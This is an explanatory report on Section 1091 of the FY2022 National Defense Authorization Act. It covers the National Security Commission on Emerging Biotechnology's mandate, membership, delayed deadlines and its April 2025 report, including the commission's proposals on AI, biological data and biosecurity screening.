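# Section 1091 of the FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act: the law that created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

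## What Congress ordered in Section 1091

Section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022 created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, or the Commission), a temporary body that advises Congress and the President on biotechnology and national defense. President Joe Biden signed the act on 27 December 2021. The Commission published its main report in April 2025, and its authority expires on 31 December 2026.

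Biotechnology is the use of living organisms, or their parts or products, to make or do something useful. Examples include brewing beer with yeast and growing insulin in engineered bacteria. Biomanufacturing uses biotechnology to make products such as medicines, chemicals, fuels or materials. The law does not define "emerging" biotechnology. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, applies the term in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) to the disciplines and techniques that let people engineer biology for medicine, agriculture and biomanufacturing. Its example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

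A National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. It permits programs, but separate appropriations acts provide the money. The act for fiscal year 2022 authorized $768.2 billion, about $25 billion more than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement* (2021), the official account of how House and Senate negotiators settled the text. Because an NDAA passes every year, members of Congress attach proposals to it that might never reach a vote alone. Congress often creates commissions this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) lists five created by the 2022 act, including one on the war in Afghanistan.

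Congress has created more than 170 temporary commissions since 1989. The Congressional Research Service explains that it does so when legislators lack expertise in a technical field, when a subject spans the jurisdictions of several committees, when a bipartisan panel is more likely to compromise than a public committee session, or when an issue needs attention. Biotechnology is an obvious candidate because drugs, crops and weapons go to different committees. Critics say that commissions are expensive, that they let legislators avoid hard decisions, and that Congress mostly ignores their recommendations. But recent experience had encouraged the sponsors of Section 1091. With Honor's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* quotes Representative Seth Moulton as saying that the results of earlier commissions on cyberspace and artificial intelligence had prompted the push for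 this one.

### From synthetic biology to emerging biotechnology

The proposal began in the House. In September 2021, Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, offered an amendment to create an executive-branch commission on synthetic biology. He championed the idea with Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat. Synthetic biology is the part of biotechnology that uses engineering principles to design new genes, cells and organisms or redesign existing ones. The House included the proposal in its NDAA as section 6444, but the Senate's version had no similar provision.

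The two chambers then skipped the formal conference in which they normally reconcile their bills, according to the National Guard Association of the United States' summary, *FY22 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). Negotiators instead wrote a compromise text, which the House passed on 7 December and the Senate on 15 December. They kept Gallagher's commission but chose, without giving reasons, to "modify the membership, scope, and administration of the commission", in the words of the Congressional Record.

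The enacted text covers biotechnology as a whole and never mentions synthetic biology. It calls for findings and recommendations, not a strategy. On the day the Senate passed the bill, Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers cells for customers, welcomed it and described a commission that would advance synthetic biology and present a strategy for American leadership in the global bioeconomy (the part of the economy that runs on biological materials and processes). Ginkgo was probably working from the House wording.

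Moving the Commission to the legislative branch had more to do with control. Under the enacted text, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, congressional leaders choose all twelve members, and the President and the Secretary of Defense choose none. The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA, choose eight of the twelve. Placement alone does not determine who appoints the members, since Congress could put a commission in the executive branch and still reserve seats for its own choices.

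The Commission reports to the congressional defense committees as well as the President. Executive-branch commissions typically report only to the President or an agency head, according to the Congressional Research Service. Leaders of the Armed Services Committees designate the Commission's chair and vice chair, and the Commission hires its own executive director. A member can be removed only for cause, after notice, by whoever holds the office that made the appointment, and with the agreement of three quarters of the serving members. The Pentagon therefore cannot pick, direct or dismiss the people advising on its work.

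### The purpose and the twelve matters

Under subsection (e), the Commission's purpose is to examine and make recommendations about emerging biotechnology as it relates to the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense". Read alone, this subsection gives the Commission a fairly narrow job.

The instruction for the review itself, in subsection (f)(1), is wider. The Commission must review advances in "emerging biotechnology and associated technologies" and consider what methods, means and investments the country needs to "advance and secure" their development. The standard is "the national security and defense needs of the United States" rather than one department's missions. Congress asked how to advance the technology rather than whether to, and left its dangers to particular items in the list that follows.

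Subsection (f)(2) lists twelve matters, lettered (A) to (L). The right-hand column below shows how far the wording of each one limits the Commission to defense or national security.

| Subject | What the Commission must consider | Tie to defense or national security |
|---|---|---|
| International competition | (A) US competitiveness; (B) ways to keep and protect a technological advantage; (C) trends in international cooperation, competition and foreign investment | Loose in (A), which only includes defense among other topics; explicit in (B) and (C) |
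| Research and industry | (D) more basic and advanced research; (E) more development and testing, growth of the bioeconomy and of commercial industry, and wider adoption of biotechnology for national security | Explicit in (D); partial in (E) |
| Workforce | (F) education and incentives to attract and keep talent | None |
| Risk and ethics | (G) risks and threats from military uses; (H) ethical, legal, social and environmental questions | Explicit in both |
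| Standards and data | (I) international standards for the tools of biotechnology, related cybersecurity and digital biosecurity; (J) data sharing among government, industry and academia | None in (I); in (J) only as a reason to protect data |
| Management | (K) the technology's potential to transform, and ways of managing it | Explicit |
| Everything else | (L) any other matter the Commission thinks relevant | National security only |

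### Farming, medicine and civilian regulation

The words food, agriculture, medicine and health do not appear in Section 1091. Still, the rest of the text is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of subsection (e), which would confine the Commission to things the Department of Defense does or buys, such as treatments for soldiers, military materials and protection against biological weapons. Subsection (f) does not name the Department. Matter (E) covers the growth of commercial industry, and matter (L) lets the Commission itself judge what is relevant. The final report may recommend action by "Congress and the Federal Government", with no limit to defense agencies.

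Medicine fits most easily, because armies have always had to worry about disease. In *New Federal Advocacy Opportunity*, the law firm Sidley Austin told its drug-industry clients to expect attention to pathogen monitoring and to vaccines and therapies for conditions such as infectious diseases and post-traumatic stress. It also warned of possible rules requiring or prohibiting data sharing, which would affect private companies well outside military contracting.

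Connecting farming to national security takes a longer argument, which the Commission made by defining the term broadly. For its purposes, NSCEB (2024) wrote, national security "includes food security, economic security, and agricultural supply chains". Under that definition, almost any question about crops can fall under matter (L). With Honor lists several bills that the Commission proposed or endorsed on this basis: one for an office of biotechnology policy in the Department of Agriculture, one for a senior national security adviser there, and one for a synthetic biology center that would award grants to colleges and universities.

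The proposal on civilian regulation stretches the mandate furthest. Another of the bills, the Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act, would write coordination among the regulating agencies into statute for the first time in nearly 40 years of US biotechnology regulation, according to JD Supra's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces Introduction of Agricultural Bills*. Matter (K) covers "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology", but only as they relate to national security and defense. The approval of an engineered crop has little to do with a military mission unless a strong domestic industry is itself a defense need. Subsection (f)(1) comes close to treating it as one, so the proposal seems to be within the mandate, though it relies on the broad language and subsection (e) provides little support.

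The Commission's descriptions of itself have varied accordingly. NSCEB's short account of its charge stays close to the statute and refers to activities of the Department of Defense, while NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* adds the aim "to prepare the United States for the biorevolution". Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, anticipated this broader scope. In CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), he called the Commission the most consequential technology provision in the act because its work could shape the civilian bioeconomy for decades. The question of scope matters little in practice, because the Commission's recommendations have no legal force, whether or not they fall within its mandate, and Congress can ignore any that overreach.

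### A text that never mentions artificial intelligence

Section 1091 does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning," though Congress was interested in the subject. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had delivered its final report earlier in 2021, and the same NDAA took up several of its recommendations, as CNAS noted at the time. The drafters may have thought AI already had its commission, but the negotiators left no explanation.

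Section 1091 covers AI through more general terms. The broadest is "associated technologies", which Congress used in the basic instruction in (f)(1) and in five of the twelve matters but did not define. On any ordinary reading, the term covers a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence or proposes new proteins for a laboratory to make.

Three other phrases cover parts of the subject. Matter (F) lists data science and bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, among the skills the country should recruit. Matter (J), on data sharing, is important because AI models for biology learn from large collections of biological data. This data is information measured or collected from living systems, such as gene sequences, along with the descriptions that make it usable. Whoever sets the terms of access to these collections influences which models researchers can build.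 The law doesn't define "digital biosecurity", in matter (I), either. The term usually means protecting biological data and computer-controlled laboratory equipment from theft, tampering or misuse, and it could easily be extended to cover software that could help someone design a pathogen.

So the statute allows the Commission to cover AI but does not require it to give the subject much attention. A commission with different members could have written a few paragraphs on AI and still complied with the law. But this one examined AI and biotechnology together, along with the automation of laboratory research, as the Congressional Research Service reported in 2025. The Commission calls the combination AIxBio.

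### Powers and limits

The Secretary of Defense and other agencies must give the Commission "full and timely cooperation", including briefings and analysis, and the head of any federal department or agency "shall furnish" information that the chair requests. The security offices of the House and Senate must speed up clearances for the Commission's staff. Only federal bodies have to supply information, because Section 1091 contains no subpoena power, so a biotechnology company or a university can decline to answer. The section also sets no penalty for an agency that is slow to cooperate.

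The Commission can hire its own staff, engage consultants and borrow employees from federal agencies free of charge. A consultant's daily pay may not exceed the rate for level IV of the federal Executive Schedule, a salary that the Congressional Research Service puts at $197,200 a year in 2026. The Department of Defense must name a liaison officer and, on request, provide the services of one of the federally funded research centers it sponsors. It *may* also provide staff, offices, administrative help and funds without repayment. Because Section 1091 does not specify an amount of money for the Commission, the Commission might depend on the Department's willingness to fund it, even though the Department does not appoint its members.

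Outside donors may give the Commission services, goods and property, but not money. The Commission must document these gifts and avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them, and its members must follow the House and Senate ethics rules for congressional employees. These rules matter because Congress wanted recognized experts "from private civilian life", and biotechnology experts often run, advise or invest in companies that could gain from federal support. Section 1091 itself does not require the Commission to publish its record of gifts or forbid members from owning shares in the industry.

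The Commission can only give advice. It cannot issue a regulation, pay for a research program or order an agency to act. Congress has sometimes given commissions more power. On five occasions, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had a commission draw up a list of military bases to close or realign, and then considered the list under special fast-track procedures. Section 1091 has no such mechanism. Each recommendation needs either new legislation or a decision by the President or an agency under existing powers, and a new program also needs an appropriation. The law does reserve two of the Commission's seats for senators and two for members of the House, who can introduce its proposals as bills themselves.

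## Appointing the members and meeting the deadlines

Eight congressional leaders appoint the Commission's twelve members. The chair and the ranking minority member (the minority party's senior member) of each Armed Services Committee choose two people each, one from their own chamber and one from outside Congress. The Speaker of the House, the House Minority Leader, and the Senate Majority and Minority Leaders choose one person each, from inside or outside Congress. Republicans and Democrats therefore get six appointments each, regardless of which party controls either chamber.

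The outsiders must be recognized experts with professional experience in at least one of three fields: emerging biotechnology, its use by policymakers and military leaders, or the implementation, funding or oversight of national security policy. A defense budget official with no scientific training can therefore qualify. The statute joins the three fields with "or", although the trade publication Inside Defense used "and" when it reported the first appointments.

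The two committee chairs jointly designate the Commission's chair, and the two ranking members jointly designate the vice chair. If one party holds both chambers, it picks the chair and the other party picks the vice chair. If the parties split the chambers, a Democrat and a Republican have to agree on each post. Members serve for the life of the Commission, so an election does not change who sits on it. Removing a member for cause requires a three-quarters vote, which is nine votes when every seat is filled.

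### The twelve members

The Armed Services leaders announced their eight choices first. *Young Named to National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, a press release from Senator Todd Young's office dated 18 March 2022, lists all eight and notes that Senator Jim Inhofe, the ranking Republican on the Senate committee, had appointed Young. Inside Defense reported that the other four names came nine months later, along with the selection of the chair and vice chair. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections* gives the full list.

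| Member | Background when appointed | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Kelly, first chair | Co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks | March 2022 |
| Senator Alex Padilla | Democrat, California | March 2022 |
| Senator Todd Young | Republican, Indiana | March 2022 |
| Representative Stephanie Bice | Republican, Oklahoma | March 2022 |
| Representative Ro Khanna | Democrat, California | March 2022 |
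| Paul Arcangeli | Staff director of the House Armed Services Committee | March 2022 |
| Alexander Titus | Google Research; earlier the Pentagon research office's assistant director for biotechnology | March 2022 |
| Dov Zakheim | Former chief financial officer of the Department of Defense | March 2022 |
| Michelle Rozo, vice chair | Former director of technology and national security at the National Security Council | December 2022 |
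| Angela Belcher | Head of biological engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | December 2022 |
| Dawn Meyerriecks | Former deputy director of the CIA for science and technology | December 2022 |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google; first chair of the Defense Innovation Board | December 2022 |

All four party leaders chose people from outside Congress, so the Commission had only four legislators, the fewest the formula allows. Of the eight outsiders, Kelly, Rozo, Belcher and Titus had worked in biotechnology or biotechnology policy. The other four came from defense, intelligence or computing. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which may help explain why this Commission gave AI so much attention even though the law did not mention it.

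Arcangeli did not clearly meet the rule that outsiders come "from private civilian life", because Young's office still described him as the House committee's staff director on the day it announced his appointment. He retired from the committee that spring, after 18 years on its staff.

### The change of chair and the empty seat

Under the formula, Senator Jack Reed and Representative Adam Smith, the Democratic committee chairs, chose Kelly. Inhofe and Representative Mike Rogers, both Republicans, chose Rozo, who had until recently advised President Biden on biotechnology.

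Kelly was still chair in December 2023, when he and Rozo signed the opening message of NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023). Young had replaced him by the end of 2024. NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) does not give a date or reason for the change, but it calls Young the chair when listing an interview he gave on 27 September, which suggests that he took over before then. Republicans controlled the House that year and Democrats controlled the Senate, so under the statute Young needed the support of both a Republican and a Democratic committee chair.

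Kelly later left the Commission altogether. *About the Commissioners*, an undated page on its website, lists the other eleven original members and does not explain the vacancy. The Congressional Research Service still gave the number as twelve on 17 April 2025, though it may have been repeating the figure in the statute. Kelly was one of the Armed Services leaders' choices, so one of those leaders can name another outsider. The law sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, and the Commission keeps all its powers in the meantime.

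### Industry ties

Kelly's position shows how closely the Commission was tied to the industry it studied. Ginkgo, which had welcomed the bill, has customers in chemicals, drugs, food and energy. Section 1091 counts outside members as federal employees while they serve but does not require them to give up their jobs. The law's instruction to avoid conflicts of interest is in the subsection on gifts, and it is unclear whether the instruction covers a member's own business.

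During Kelly's time as chair, the Commission sought public money for biotechnology. According to NSCEB, commissioners urged the Secretary of Commerce in September 2023 to favor biotechnology when choosing regional technology hubs. In October they asked the House and Senate Appropriations Committees for the highest possible funding for the Defense Production Act account, which the Pentagon uses to build up domestic industry. In November they asked the Secretary of Defense to prioritize biotechnology within that account. The requests were for the sector as a whole, but Kelly was an executive in that sector while he led the Commission.

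By November 2023, the Commission had consulted about 174 companies and industry associations, 60 government offices, 51 international entities, 33 colleges and universities, and 22 think tanks and national laboratories. Companies and their associations made up slightly more than half of the total, which is understandable for a body that had to work out how to make an industry grow. But it means that those with the most to gain from federal support supplied much of the evidence for it.

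### A late start

Every deadline in Section 1091 runs from the Commission's establishment date, 26 January 2022, and its leaders and members missed all the original deadlines.

| Step | Date under the original law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 12 March 2022 | Eight announced on 18 March 2022, four in December 2022 |
| Interim report | 26 January 2023 | Dated December 2023, about eleven months late |
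| Final report | 26 January 2024 | Issued on 8 April 2025, more than fourteen months late |
| End of the Commission | 18 months after the final report | 31 December 2026, a fixed date that Congress set later |

The interim report may have been even later. Its timeline gives December 2023 as the publication date, but the NSCEB update says the Commission released it "at the beginning of 2024".

The law set a tight timetable. It gave the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings, 30 days from the Commission's establishment to consult the Commission and find it an office. That deadline fell about two weeks before the deadline for Congress's leaders to appoint members, so the Commission might not yet have had any members to consult.

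The slow appointments made the later deadlines impossible to meet. The Commission did not have all its members until December 2022, and it held its first official meeting in April 2023, almost three months after the interim report was due. When the committees' leaders announced the last members, only weeks of the first year were left, but they still repeated the one-year and two-year deadlines.

From April 2023 the full Commission met every four to six weeks, and smaller groups of members worked on particular subjects, such as the risk of misuse. The final report came out two years after the first meeting, roughly the time Congress had allowed for the whole job, but the Commission had started more than fourteen months late. The work may have taken slightly less time. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) reported that the Commission had completed the text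 in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and cut the staff of the health agencies. The report therefore does not reflect these large changes in federal support for biology, although it was published after them.

### The clause on late appointments

Under Section 1091, a leader who did not make an appointment within 45 days of the Commission's establishment lost the authority to make it, and the Commission shrank by one seat. A clause like this stops one slow or unwilling leader from delaying the whole Commission.

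Read literally, the clause abolished the four party leaders' seats in March 2022. Rozo, Belcher, Meyerriecks and Schmidt would then never have been members, and Rozo could not have been vice chair, because the law requires the vice chair to be a member. The eight Armed Services appointments are less clear, because the clause depends on when a leader makes an appointment. The leaders announced them six days after the deadline but may have made them earlier. If they were also late, the Commission would have had no valid members.

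The rule on vacancies does not solve the problem, because it lets a leader fill an empty seat the same way it was first filled, but under the lapse clause the seat no longer exists. Everyone treated the appointments as valid, beginning with the Armed Services leaders, who announced twelve members "pursuant to" Section 1091. The defect had limited consequences because an advisory body issues nothing binding for anyone to challenge.

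### H.R. 9900 and the changes to the deadlines

Khanna, one of the commissioners, introduced H.R. 9900, the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), on 1 October 2024. The bill would have replaced the penalty for late appointments with a statement that such appointments "shall nevertheless be considered valid". It would also have allowed three years and six months for the final report and ended the Commission on 31 December 2026, regardless of when the report appeared.

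Khanna's bill would insert "and 6 months" after "3 years", whereas the original law allowed two years for the final report. Congress must therefore have already moved the deadline to 26 January 2025. It had probably done so by December 2023, because the interim report gave December 2024 as the planned date for the final report, which would have missed the two-year deadline but met the three-year one. The bill would also remove the penalty for late appointments, which was still in the law almost two years after the last four members had joined.

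H.R. 9900 was only a proposal, but its end date did become law, most likely as part of a larger act. The Commission's September 2026 newsletter states that "our statutory authority from Congress expires on December 31, 2026" (NSCEB, 2026). It does not name the act that set the date, and the date alone does not show whether Congress also validated the late appointments or allowed the extra six months.

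If the amended law gave the Commission three years and six months, the final report was due on 26 July 2025 and was finished more than three months early. Under a three-year limit, it was 72 days late. The longer limit seems more likely, because Congress adopted the end date from the same proposal.

### The end of the Commission

Under the original rule, the Commission would have closed on 8 October 2026, 18 months after it submitted its final report. The fixed date gave it twelve more weeks. The extra time is useful because the Commission wants its proposals in the NDAA, which Congress often finishes in December, as it did in 2021.

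The fixed date also meant that a late report would leave the Commission less time to promote its recommendations. Under the older 18-month rule, a delay in the report postponed the Commission's closure by the same amount. In its interim report, the Commission followed that rule and expected to publish its final report in December 2024 and close in June 2026. But by July 2024, three months before Khanna introduced his bill, NSCEB was writing that its work would "continue through 2026", so it may already have been expecting an extension.

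The Commission ended up with almost 21 months between its final report and its closing date. It says its directive is to make recommendations and support their implementation, but the original Section 1091 includes only the first task. The section orders a review and two reports, and assigns no duties after the final report. The Commission has used the time to work with legislators on bills, publish further analysis and travel the country. By August 2026 it had visited 27 states to meet companies, universities and officials.

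In the September newsletter, the Commission's executive director, Caitlin Frazer, wrote that the Commission had four months left "before we disappear into the sunset" and asked each partner organization to think of one new action it would take in 2027. The newsletter contains no request for more time. Section 1091 as enacted names no successor, so any work after 31 December 2026 depends on those organizations, federal agencies and the legislators who served as commissioners, unless Congress passes another extension before then.

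## The April 2025 report and its proposals on artificial intelligence

NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the final report that Section 1091 required, warned that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had three years to respond. It made 49 recommendations to Congress and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. Nearly two thirds of that money would go to research and data, and much of the argument for spending it depends on AI.

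The Commission did its research between April 2023 and February 2025. Its members and staff consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited sites across the United States, and reviewed classified and open material. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and issued a classified annex.

The Commission also sought outside advice on AI. It sponsored a workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024), where participants considered how people might misuse automated laboratories and the consequences of investing or not investing in them. In a later study for the Commission, the academies proposed a research network, led by the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to produce datasets for AI and run pilot test sites.

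### Three years to act

The Commission warned that the United States must act "in the next three years" or "risk falling behind", perhaps permanently. It set a deadline of April 2028 for action but did not predict when China would pull ahead. BioCentury, however, reported the warning as a forecast that China would take the lead within three years unless the government acted urgently.

There is good evidence that China has risen quickly in biotechnology. Chinese companies' share of new clinical trials rose from 3 percent in 2013 to 28 percent in 2023. Chinese researchers published 13 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology in 2010 and 60 percent in 2023, while the American share fell from 45 percent to 7 percent. In a 2024 trade-group survey, 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies said they depended on contractors based in China for at least part of their manufacturing.

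But these figures don't add up to three years, and the report's summary and introduction state the window without deriving it. The Commission's account of who was ahead also varied. Young and Rozo wrote in their opening letter that the United States was falling behind in key areas, while the first chapter describes it as the global leader "for now". By the Commission's count, the country still had more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel Prize winners than any other, and its capital markets were four times the size of China's. Both descriptions can be true, since a country can lead overall while losing ground, but the claim that the United States could never recover the lead is harder to support.

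The Commission relied on AI to argue that the United States could face a lasting disadvantage. It predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and wrote that if China reached it first, the United States would never catch up. ChatGPT is a poor precedent for that claim, because competitors in both countries built comparable systems within a few years of its release. The Commission's evidence about Chinese AI is also weak. Its main example is BioMap, a company that announced a life-science model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and calls it the largest of its kind, but size alone doesn't show what a model can do. The case for a lasting disadvantage seems stronger in manufacturing, where new factories and suppliers take years to establish.

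### Six areas and $15 billion

The Congressional Research Service's summary for Congress groups the recommendations by the report's six priority areas. The costs below are sums of the amounts in the Commission's funding table.

| Area | Recommendations | Five-year cost | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National priority | 3 | $182 million | A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President |
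| Private sector | 13 | $2.64 billion | Simpler regulation, an investment fund for startups, shared plants for trial production |
| Defense | 10 | $1.41 billion | Commercial plants for products the military needs, limits on US investment in Chinese biotechnology |
| Research and data | 9 | $9.76 billion | Shared biological data, large research challenges, protection against misuse |
| Workforce | 7 | $633 million | Training for federal employees and manufacturing workers |
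| Allies and partners | 7 | $520 million | Joint research, secure supply chains, common standards |

The wording separates priorities from the rest: Congress "must" carry out 18 of the recommendations and "should" carry out the other 31.

The total of $15.142 billion is inexact. The table gives $890 million for data standards, but an appendix lists $640 million for the same recommendation. Using the lower figure reduces the total to $14.892 billion, just under the minimum the Commission said the country needed. Sixteen recommendations have a listed cost of zero, including one that would reduce federal revenue, at least at first, by restoring the immediate tax deduction for research spending.

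NSCEB argued that a smaller amount could hamper innovation and product development, and that acting early would avoid a much larger rescue like the one Congress passed for semiconductors in 2022. It described the money as a way to "unleash more private capital". Most of the money would pay for public research, though, and the startup fund would get only $1.065 billion.

The 2025 cuts to federal research complicate the figure further, since the report, by BioCentury's account, predates them. Its endnotes cite web pages that staff consulted as late as 19 March 2025, so some editing continued after the cuts began. The argument is still based on the earlier situation, when federal research spending had stagnated at 0.6 percent of the economy, down from nearly 2 percent in the 1960s. After the cuts, part of any new $15 billion would only replace what agencies had lost. The Commission was also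 asking regulators to approve products faster just as the Trump administration was pushing out a quarter of the staff at one of the main regulators, the Food and Drug Administration.

### The white papers of January 2024

The Commission's staff had published their first detailed thinking on AI in four white papers in January 2024. Commissioners contributed to the papers but did not necessarily adopt them as official positions.

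NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools. Chatbots learn from written text and answer anyone in plain language. Biological design tools learn from data such as gene sequences and molecular structures, and predict how biological systems behave or help design new ones. At the time, using them took training in both biology and computer science. The staff saw a risk that someone would use AI to make a harmful biological agent, and another that the United States would use AI too little and lose ground. NSCEB's *Emerging Technologies* (2024) adds examples, many from medicine because of the country's long investment in health research.

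NSCEB's staff paper *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they repeated information already on the internet and could not replace hands-on laboratory training. The staff were more concerned about malicious experts using biological design tools, but acknowledged that few studies had measured the danger from either kind of model. They also foresaw chatbots operating design tools for people without the expertise, though they thought this was far off.

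The judgment about language models is now out of date. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that these models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger work with AI help.

The last paper, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), proposed a central office for biological data, a supercomputer dedicated to biotechnology, and a network of automated laboratories. It also suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee an independent group to assess the biological risks of AI models. The data and laboratory proposals became recommendations in the final report, but the report made no separate recommendations for the supercomputer or the independent group.

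### Why data, computing and laboratories matter

The Commission's argument for AI starts from the complexity of living things. Researchers often cannot predict what a genetic change will do, so they have to make the change and see. A model trained on enough measurements can predict the result even when nobody fully understands the mechanism.

The work then runs in a cycle. A model learns patterns from biological data and proposes a design, such as the sequence of a new enzyme. A laboratory makes the enzyme and measures how it behaves. The measurements go into the training data, so the next model can propose better designs. The Commission describes the engineering side of this cycle as "model, make, and measure".

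Its main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape strongly affects what it does, and many medicines work by fitting that shape. NSCEB puts the number of possible shapes for a single protein at 10^300, far too many to check. AlphaFold predicts most structures to within the width of an atom, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that laboratories had built over decades, mostly one structure at a time, following strict rules for describing each entry.

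Few areas of biology have an archive like that. Language models could learn from text that people had already put online, but a new biological measurement usually requires an experiment. Existing data also sits in separate collections with different formats, so a researcher may need months to answer one question. Computing power limits the size of the models and the number of designs researchers can examine. A model can generate designs much faster than people can test them by hand, so laboratory work soon slows the cycle. Robots can run more experiments and record them consistently.

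AlphaFold is better evidence for the point about data than for the Commission's hopes for speed. It solved one well-defined problem with an unusually clean dataset, and predicting the behavior of a whole cell is much harder. In one diagram, the Commission contrasted today's "years to decades" and billions of dollars with a future of "days to months" and thousands of dollars. Both versions end with scaling up production and bringing a product to market, and designing a product faster doesn't shorten its clinical trials.

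### The AI-related recommendations

The Commission put most of its AI proposals in its fourth chapter.

| Number | What the government would do | Lead | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1a | Build a Web of Biological Data, one entry point to standardized datasets | Department of Energy | $700 million |
| 4.1b | Define "AI-ready" biological data and require it in federally funded work | NIST | $890 million |
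| 4.1c | Sequence the genomes of organisms on public lands | Department of the Interior | $355 million |
| 4.1d | Create a network of cloud labs, automated laboratories that researchers control remotely | National Science Foundation | $80 million |
| 4.2a | Check that existing rules keep bulk and sensitive biological data from China, and add powers if needed | Congress | $0 |
| 4.3a | Set up six Centers for Biotechnology in the national laboratories | Department of Energy | $1.2 billion |
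| 4.3b | Fund a research challenge to make biology predictable to engineer | Executive Office of the President | $5 billion |
| 4.3c | Fund a research challenge to make larger-scale production predictable, fast and affordable | Executive Office of the President | $490 million |
| 4.4a | Improve safety and security, possibly through a single new body | Department of Commerce | $1.04 billion |

The Web of Biological Data would begin with data from federally funded research, and one national laboratory would manage the system. Its access controls would depend on the sensitivity of the data, so a plant genome would need less protection than a medical record. Under recommendation 4.1b, data would count as AI-ready only if software could retrieve it within a year of collection and it included the raw measurements, experimental controls and machine-readable descriptions. NIST would test this definition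 for two years before enforcing it. The Commission wanted to write the requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but that regulation governs federal contracts, and most university research is funded by grants.

The sequencing program would start in five national parks, expand to 20 more, and then move to other federal land. Organisms in extreme places such as Yellowstone's hot springs may have useful genes that no collection contains. The cloud labs would start with at least two new facilities, with at least three more later.

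The proposed spending doesn't quite match the Commission's account of the bottlenecks. The three data recommendations would receive $1.945 billion. The cloud labs would receive about half of one percent of the total budget, even though the Commission acknowledged that automated laboratories are expensive to build and staff. Computing has no separate recommendation, but researchers would get access to supercomputers through the six new centers, which would also provide measuring equipment and take on projects with a real chance of failure.

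Recommendation 4.3b would receive $5 billion of the $15 billion. Its goals include working out how genes produce physical traits and building a "digital twin" of a cell, a computer model that predicts what the cell will do. Teams would receive basic funding, more money as they reached milestones, and large awards for success. The Commission deliberately left open which agencies should fund which parts. This gives scientists freedom to choose promising projects but makes the $5 billion hard to check.

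Recommendation 4.2a deals with data that could identify a person or group. A 2024 executive order and a law passed the same year already restrict some transfers to foreign adversaries, and the Commission wanted Congress to hold hearings on whether they work. It also wanted Congress to keep reviewing which data is sensitive. Data on gut microbes, for instance, seemed harmless until researchers found that it could identify individuals. Restricting data conflicts somewhat with the AlphaFold example, since the Protein Data Bank is open to scientists everywhere. The Commission proposed putting tight controls mainly on human data and sharing most other data widely, though it would also protect some commercial secrets.

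### Protection against misuse

AI could help people design more harmful organisms as well as better medicines. The Commission was concerned that existing safeguards mostly control access to listed pathogens and work less well for new or poorly understood risks. AI-assisted protein design makes this gap more serious, because a new design may not resemble anything on a list.

Gene synthesis, the step that turns a digital sequence into physical DNA, is one place to catch a dangerous design. Companies can screen an order by checking both the sequence and the customer. NSCEB noted that, as of February 2025, the federal screening standards were voluntary and the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance. The Commission found that many of the agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity treated this work as secondary to their main missions.

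In Recommendation 4.4a, the Commission called on Congress to direct the executive branch to fix these problems. As "one solution", it proposed a new body in the Department of Commerce that would enforce gene synthesis screening, license high-containment laboratories and fund safety research, including machine-learning tools for judging unfamiliar sequences. Scientists could report concerns without fear of blame. The new body would also test advanced tools, which could include AI models, for weaknesses, but the recommendation does not require developers to test their models before release.

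### Competition and safety

Biosecurity specialists had asked for such a requirement a year before the final report. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* on behalf of four organizations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Federation of American Scientists. They supported many of the staff's ideas but wanted mandatory evaluations of highly capable AI models before deployment, at least for the risk that a model could help someone revive an extinct pandemic virus or create a new one. They argued that focusing on these severe risks would let most work on AI and biology go ahead unobstructed.

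Hopkins and colleagues also objected to making competition the main guide to oversight. In the white paper on policy options, the staff had proposed comparing the United States with its adversaries so that the country could set oversight rules without "ceding any competitive advantage". Hopkins and colleagues answered that the rules should first protect the public from the gravest risks, above all pandemics. They wanted every gene synthesis provider to screen customers and orders, and they wanted strict checks on cloud lab users before or alongside any national network.

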